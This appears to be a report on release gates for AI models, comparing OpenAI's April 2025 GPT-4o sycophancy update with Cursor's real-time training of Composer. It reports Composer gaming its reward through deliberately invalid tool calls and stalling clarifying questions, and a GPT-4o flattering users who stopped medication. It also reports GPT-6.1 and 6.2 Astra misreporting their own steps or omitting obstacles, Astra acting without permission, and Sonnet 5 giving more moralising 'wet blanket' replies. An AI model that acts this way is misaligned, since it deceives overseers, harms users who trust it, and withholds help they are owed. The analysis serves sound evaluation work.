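OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how changes that are harmless alone could do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a correction 0.5 points above an agreeing answer, while user approval scores the agreeing answer 0.8 points above the correction. If approval has 20% of the total weight, the correction leads by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24 points. Now suppose two changes each add 10 percentage points to the weight of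 approval. The correction still leads after either change alone, by 0.11 points, but after both the agreeing answer leads by 0.02, so training starts to favour agreement.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This change might discourage empty flattery, but long-term satisfaction is still a preference signal, and a user can be satisfied with a false answer for years.

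The longer account, published on 2 May, dealt with the release process. The tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used its tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. The company promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was imperfect and A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

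Outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI kept these promises. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes, arranged no independent verification and disclosed no benchmarks for deciding when to release a model. OpenAI has at least announced later changes more openly. When it replaced ChatGPT's default model in August 2026, it published a system card the same day (*GPT-5.6*, 2026).

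### Whether a factual evaluator would have caught the fault

OpenAI gave no accuracy figures for the update in either account, so it is uncertain what a factual test would have found. The replies that users reported, several of which Georgetown Law collected, give some indication. The table lists a suggested test for each of the collected replies.

| Reported reply | Could an answer key cover it? | Suitable test |
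|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication | Partly, since the risks of stopping a medicine are documented | Medical questions with a stated mistaken belief |
| Praised a user who had stopped medication and heard radio signals through the walls | Partly | Conversations that experts mark |
| Insisted, after an hour of conversation, that a user was a divine messenger | Not with a short reference answer | Long conversations that experts mark |
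| Praised a joke business idea | No | Hands-on testing, or a checklist for honest criticism |

Plain factual questions would probably have missed most of the fault in GPT-4o. A model can correctly name the capital of Australia and still congratulate someone on a dangerous decision. OpenAI described the fault as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and much of that involves no checkable claim.

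Questions in which the user states a mistaken belief would have been more likely to catch the problem. In the warmth experiments described earlier, which included GPT-4o, such questions revealed a loss of accuracy that multiple-choice tests mostly missed. Those models were trained on rewritten conversations, not on clicks, so the result is only a rough guide to what happened in April 2025.

Such a test would also have measured compliance with a rule OpenAI already had. The company's published rules of behaviour, as Georgetown Law quotes them, state that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases an objective question. The paired difference measures that dependence by comparing accuracy with and without the mistaken belief.

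The test could have been small. Suppose accuracy on questions with a stated belief had fallen by 11 points, and the old and new versions had disagreed on 20% of them. With 200 questions, the 95% interval for the fall would run from about 5 to 17 points. OpenAI might not have had to write many of the questions. Georgetown Law points to two public sets of sycophancy tests and to a 2023 Anthropic study that collected 266 misconceptions.

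The test set-up would have mattered as much as the questions. OpenAI would have had to test the model with all the changes combined, because each had looked harmless alone. It would also have had to include the system prompt, since one of its model designers said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Some tests would have needed users' saved memories too, because OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that this happened generally.

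Even a clear failure on a factual test might not have stopped the release, because OpenAI did not normally block releases over those tests. A bad score could still have helped the testers, who had only a vague impression to weigh against favourable numbers.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Developers usually train coding models in simulated programming environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can simulate the computer fairly well, but finds it much harder to simulate the person giving the instructions. Cursor therefore also trains on real sessions, an approach it used first for Tab, another of its models, and then for Composer.

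Each cycle works as follows:

1. People use the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Cursor converts their responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to change the model's weights and makes a new checkpoint.
4. It runs the checkpoint on its test suites, including one called CursorBench, and looks for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it deploys the checkpoint and begins again.

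Because Cursor works this fast, the sessions come from the same model it is training, or nearly the same one. Older data would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The feedback is also noisy, so each cycle needs a lot of it.

Cursor reported three improvements to Composer 1.5 from A/B tests:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edits stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
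| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give no margins of error or numbers of users, so it is hard to judge how certain the first two changes are. None of the three is a direct measure of correctness, but whether an edit stays in the code is probably a better guide to it than a thumbs-up in a chat. A programmer who runs the code will often see a faulty edit fail and remove it, whereas someone who asks about an unfamiliar medicine may have no way to notice a mistake.

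The test suites are a release gate, since a poor result can stop a checkpoint, but they may not be a held-out factual evaluator. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues do not mention whether Cursor keeps the questions and graders out of training, or how large a drop counts as significant. A coding test can also miss false statements the model makes about the code, such as a wrong explanation of why a program failed.

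### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer uses tools, for example to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then avoided a negative reward.

If success scores 1 point and failure scores −1, a model with a 20% chance of success on a task averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points for a genuine attempt. A broken request scores 0, so the model does better on average by breaking the request whenever its chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as negative examples.

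The second exploit was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it was not penalised for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the share of responses with an edit would have fallen steeply.

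This exploit could also have raised one of the figures in the A/B test, the share of edits that users keep. Suppose users make 80 easy requests and 20 risky ones, and keep 90% of the edits on easy requests and 40% on risky ones. A model that attempts everything makes 100 edits, of which users keep 80. If it replaces all the risky edits with questions, it makes 80 edits, of which users keep 72. The share rises from 80% to 90%, but users get 8 fewer useful edits. Cursor therefore needs to track how often the model edits at all, just as a factual test has to count abstentions.

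### Whether users are a sufficient check

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, because any part of the system that collects feedback and turns it into a reward can have faults. But they think exploits are harder to get away with than in a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score, because real users want to finish their work and will object if the model doesn't help. They argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it produces a better model by definition, and that each attempted exploit reveals a fault Cursor can fix.

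The argument depends on that condition. Users want correct code, but Cursor can reward only what it sees them do, and users can't react to an error they haven't noticed. A security hole or a failure on rare inputs may take months to appear, while most of Composer's feedback comes within an hour.

| Of 100 edits | Current model | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 65 |
| Wrong, and the user notices | 20 | 10 |
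| Wrong, and the user does not notice | 10 | 25 |
| Users keep | 80 | 90 |

In this invented case, users keep more of the new checkpoint's edits even though fewer are correct. The 25 unnoticed mistakes are accepted errors, and more user data of the same kind would not reveal them. To find them, Cursor would need tests written by people who know the right result, or expert reviews of edits that users kept.

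Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect future models to work for hours before returning to the user. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result. Users may find it easier to tell whether the whole task succeeded, but they will also have more of the model's work to check at once.

The GPT-4o update is evidence both for and against relying on users. The trial group liked the model, which gave false reassurance. After the full release, user feedback helped OpenAI recognise the fault within two days. Many users could see the exaggerated flattery for themselves, but they would have been much less likely to notice a 4-point fall in the accuracy of answers about drug interactions.

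### The two release processes compared

| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Cursor Composer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, added to other rewards | Responses to the model's work in real sessions |
| Check besides user approval | Offline tests, safety tests and expert testers | Test suites, including CursorBench |
| Power to block | Safety tests could block, but hallucination tests mostly tracked progress | Poor results on the suites stop a checkpoint |
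| Speed | Five major updates in about a year | Up to one checkpoint every five hours |
| How the company found the fault | Monitoring and user feedback after release | Monitoring, in the case of the clarifying questions |
| Response | New system prompt, then the previous model | Changed rewards |

Cursor had a clearer rule for stopping a release than OpenAI, which had a wider range of tests. In both cases, a reward favoured the model's fault and no test caught it before release.

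Cursor's rapid releases limit the harm from a single bad checkpoint, because a replacement can follow within hours, but they make gradual decline harder to detect. At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could release about 34 a week. If each lost 0.1 points of accuracy, the model would lose 3.4 points in a week. Ruling out a loss as small as 0.1 points would require about a million questions per checkpoint at the disagreement rate in the running example. Successive checkpoints probably disagree less, which would shrink the test, but it would still be far too large to run every five hours.

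Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If Cursor blocked every checkpoint that was significantly worse at the 5% level, it would reject one or two checkpoints a week that had not actually become worse. A looser rule would reject fewer of these but let more small declines through.

A company that releases this often could use two gates, a quick suite on every checkpoint to catch large faults and a weekly comparison with a fixed older version on a larger set of held-out questions. With a 2-point margin, the weekly test would need about 2,750 questions, assuming the two versions are equally accurate. The company would use the held-out set 52 times a year instead of about 1,750, so it would have much less opportunity to tune the model to the answers.

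### Factual tests in current system cards

Soon after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began to publish hallucination rates on a page separate from its system cards, the reports that developers publish with models to describe their tests and known risks. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, the company said it used these results as one part of its decisions about safety and deployment, but did not present them as fixed pass marks.

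OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a test built from real ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. OpenAI measures how often a new model makes any error, and how often it repeats the error the user reported. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially when it had little time to reason. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because it chose conversations that tend to cause errors.

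The test uses realistic requests, but it has weaknesses as a release gate. It covers only errors that users noticed, so it can't show whether the new model makes more of the errors they miss. It may also favour the new model if some of the reported errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, since Sol would then be tested on questions chosen because it got them wrong.

OpenAI does not state a pass mark for this test or say whether it keeps the conversations out of training. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Fortune (2026) that the card gives barely any details of the hallucination evaluation, including the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't calculate a margin of error.

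OpenAI is more specific about other tests in the same card. Half the prompts in its fixed tests of jailbreaks, or attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help, come from an attacking program that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. It built some of its tests of whether the model respects restrictions only after training had finished. It also requires models in this class to pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely. So OpenAI already holds out some tests and uses some as gates, but it does not report doing either for factual accuracy.

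The card also covers health. On HealthBench Professional, a public test of help for clinicians, Astra scored 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. These scores include a penalty of 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because longer answers have more chances to meet the grading criteria. OpenAI says that gains on this test have predicted gains on other held-out evaluations, which suggests that it has private tests to compare with the public one.

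Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the tests. A developer who uses a score to decide whether to release a model therefore also needs to check the test software first, for example by running the tests on an old model whose score is already known.

Anthropic publishes results from several outside tests. Its September 2026 card, discussed earlier, reports results on the public questions of AA-Omniscience and the public part of MASK. A developer can try to filter public questions out of its training data, but outsiders can't easily confirm that it succeeded. The card's overall judgements concern more extreme dangers than these tests measure. For alignment, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low after incidents in cybersecurity tests made the company less certain.

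Some of Anthropic's tests are closer to what the GPT-4o update needed. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model rejected false premises in questions 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. In a multilingual test, it answered incorrectly 12.1% of the time and said it was unsure 55.2% of the time. Such comparisons show whether a model has improved, but not how bad a result would have stopped the release.

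The choice of score can matter as much as the pass mark. The news article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it did not know the right one. A release gate based on accuracy alone would have favoured the model, but one based on avoiding wrong answers might have blocked it.

Google's clearest published example of a held-out factual test is the private part of the FACTS leaderboard. The leaderboard only ranks models, so Google would have to set a minimum score before using it as a release gate.

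### When OpenAI cancelled a release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken. This is the clearest sign that OpenAI has kept its 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch.

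Honesty was only part of the reason. The model also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure because its agents had recently broken into other organisations' systems. So the decision doesn't show that a fall in honesty alone, or in factual accuracy, would stop a release.

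OpenAI next released GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, even though it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI may have judged this fault less serious, or decided that the model's similar results on most other alignment tests outweighed it. According to the system card, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI also found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well, and partly fixed this before the release by adjusting when they refuse high-risk requests. OpenAI hasn't published a threshold, so outsiders can't tell why one decline in honesty contributed to a cancellation and another did not.

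According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to keep the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra, look for the cause of the faults and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. If the new rewards resemble the tests that exposed the faults, OpenAI will need different tests to judge the next model.

### A decision table

A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing down the rule before testing. In the table below, accuracy "holds" if the checkpoint passes the non-inferiority test described earlier.

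| Approval | Accuracy | Decision | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises or holds | Release | Check high-risk subjects and stated mistaken beliefs first |
| Rises | Falls beyond the margin | Do not release | Find which update caused the fall, and whether users preferred the wrong answers |
| Falls | Rises or holds | Investigate before deciding | Find out whether users dislike being corrected or have a real complaint, such as slow or unclear answers |
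| Falls | Falls beyond the margin | Do not release | Return to the current model and review the training |
| Rises or falls | Interval extends beyond the margin | Do not release yet | Test more questions |

In the running example, users prefer the new checkpoint, but the interval for its fall in accuracy runs from 1.7 to 6.3 points. The checkpoint fails with a 2-point margin, though strictly it belongs in the last row, because the true fall might be slightly less than 2 points. Testing on more questions could settle this, but probably won't make the checkpoint pass. It also lost 11 points when users stated a mistaken belief, and 15 points on medical questions.

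The more useful next step is to train versions that each leave out one update. If accuracy recovers without the thumbs-up reward, the developer can drop that reward or reduce its weight, then test the new version on fresh questions. Even if users prefer the failed checkpoint, that isn't a reason to restore the reward.

When approval falls but accuracy holds, the developer needs to read some of the conversations. People may dislike a model because it has stopped flattering them, or because it now gives long lectures before answering. Only the second is a fault. It can help to measure approval separately for correct and incorrect answers. The fall is less worrying if it occurs mainly on answers that correctly point out a user's mistake.

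The GPT-4o update doesn't fit in any row because OpenAI did not publish a measurement of its accuracy. A missing result should be treated like an uncertain one. The testers' doubts suggested what to measure next.

### Objections to a strict gate

Delaying a better model harms users. Suppose they ask a million factual questions a day, and a new model is 2 percentage points more accurate than the current one. Holding it back for a week means 140,000 fewer correct answers. Releasing a model that is 4 points less accurate than the current one and withdrawing it after four days means 160,000 fewer. A gate that often blocks good models can therefore do as much harm as an occasional bad release.

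With the question counts given earlier, an unchanged model still has a 20% chance of failing. The developer could allow a retest, but with unlimited retests, a model that should fail would eventually pass by chance. A model whose true loss equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing a single test, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. The developer would do better to fix the number of retests in advance and combine all the results.

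A developer can shorten the delay by choosing tests that match the risk. If a change affects the model's tone, testing it on questions in which users express feelings and mistaken beliefs is more urgent than running another full set of mathematics problems. The developer can also release the model to a small group first and keep the old version ready to restore. This limits the harm from a mistake, but the developer learns how accurate the model is only if someone checks its answers.

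Another objection is that a gate catches only the problems it tests for. A model could pass every factual question and still encourage someone to stop taking medication. A gate can even increase this risk if staff treat a pass as proof that the model is safe. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers noticed something that its metrics did not show, which is a good case for letting testers delay a release as well. To keep them from blocking a release over a vague concern, the developer could ask them to describe the problem and then spend a day or two writing prompts that test for it.

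The developer can also choose a measure that rewards the wrong behaviour. For example, a gate that counts only correct answers favours the guessing that Kalai and colleagues warn about, so it also needs a limit on wrong answers.

The hardest objection is that a release gate can miss a decline in helpfulness. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, hallucination and sycophancy had both fallen markedly since Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic reported that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. A gate that tested only for false statements and flattery would have missed this. GPT-6.1 Astra had the opposite mix of changes. It was better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits users had set.

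A developer can set separate minimums for accuracy and helpfulness rather than use a single combined score, which would again let popularity make up for false answers. Among the models that meet both minimums, the developer can choose the one users like best. If none meets both, the developer keeps the current model.

If the current model has a fault, such as a security weakness, that is more urgent than a small loss of accuracy, a developer may reasonably make an exception, provided that someone records the reason and sets a date for repairing the loss. Withdrawing a model involves a similar trade-off. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, it removed the flattery but also gave up the update's fresher data and memory changes.
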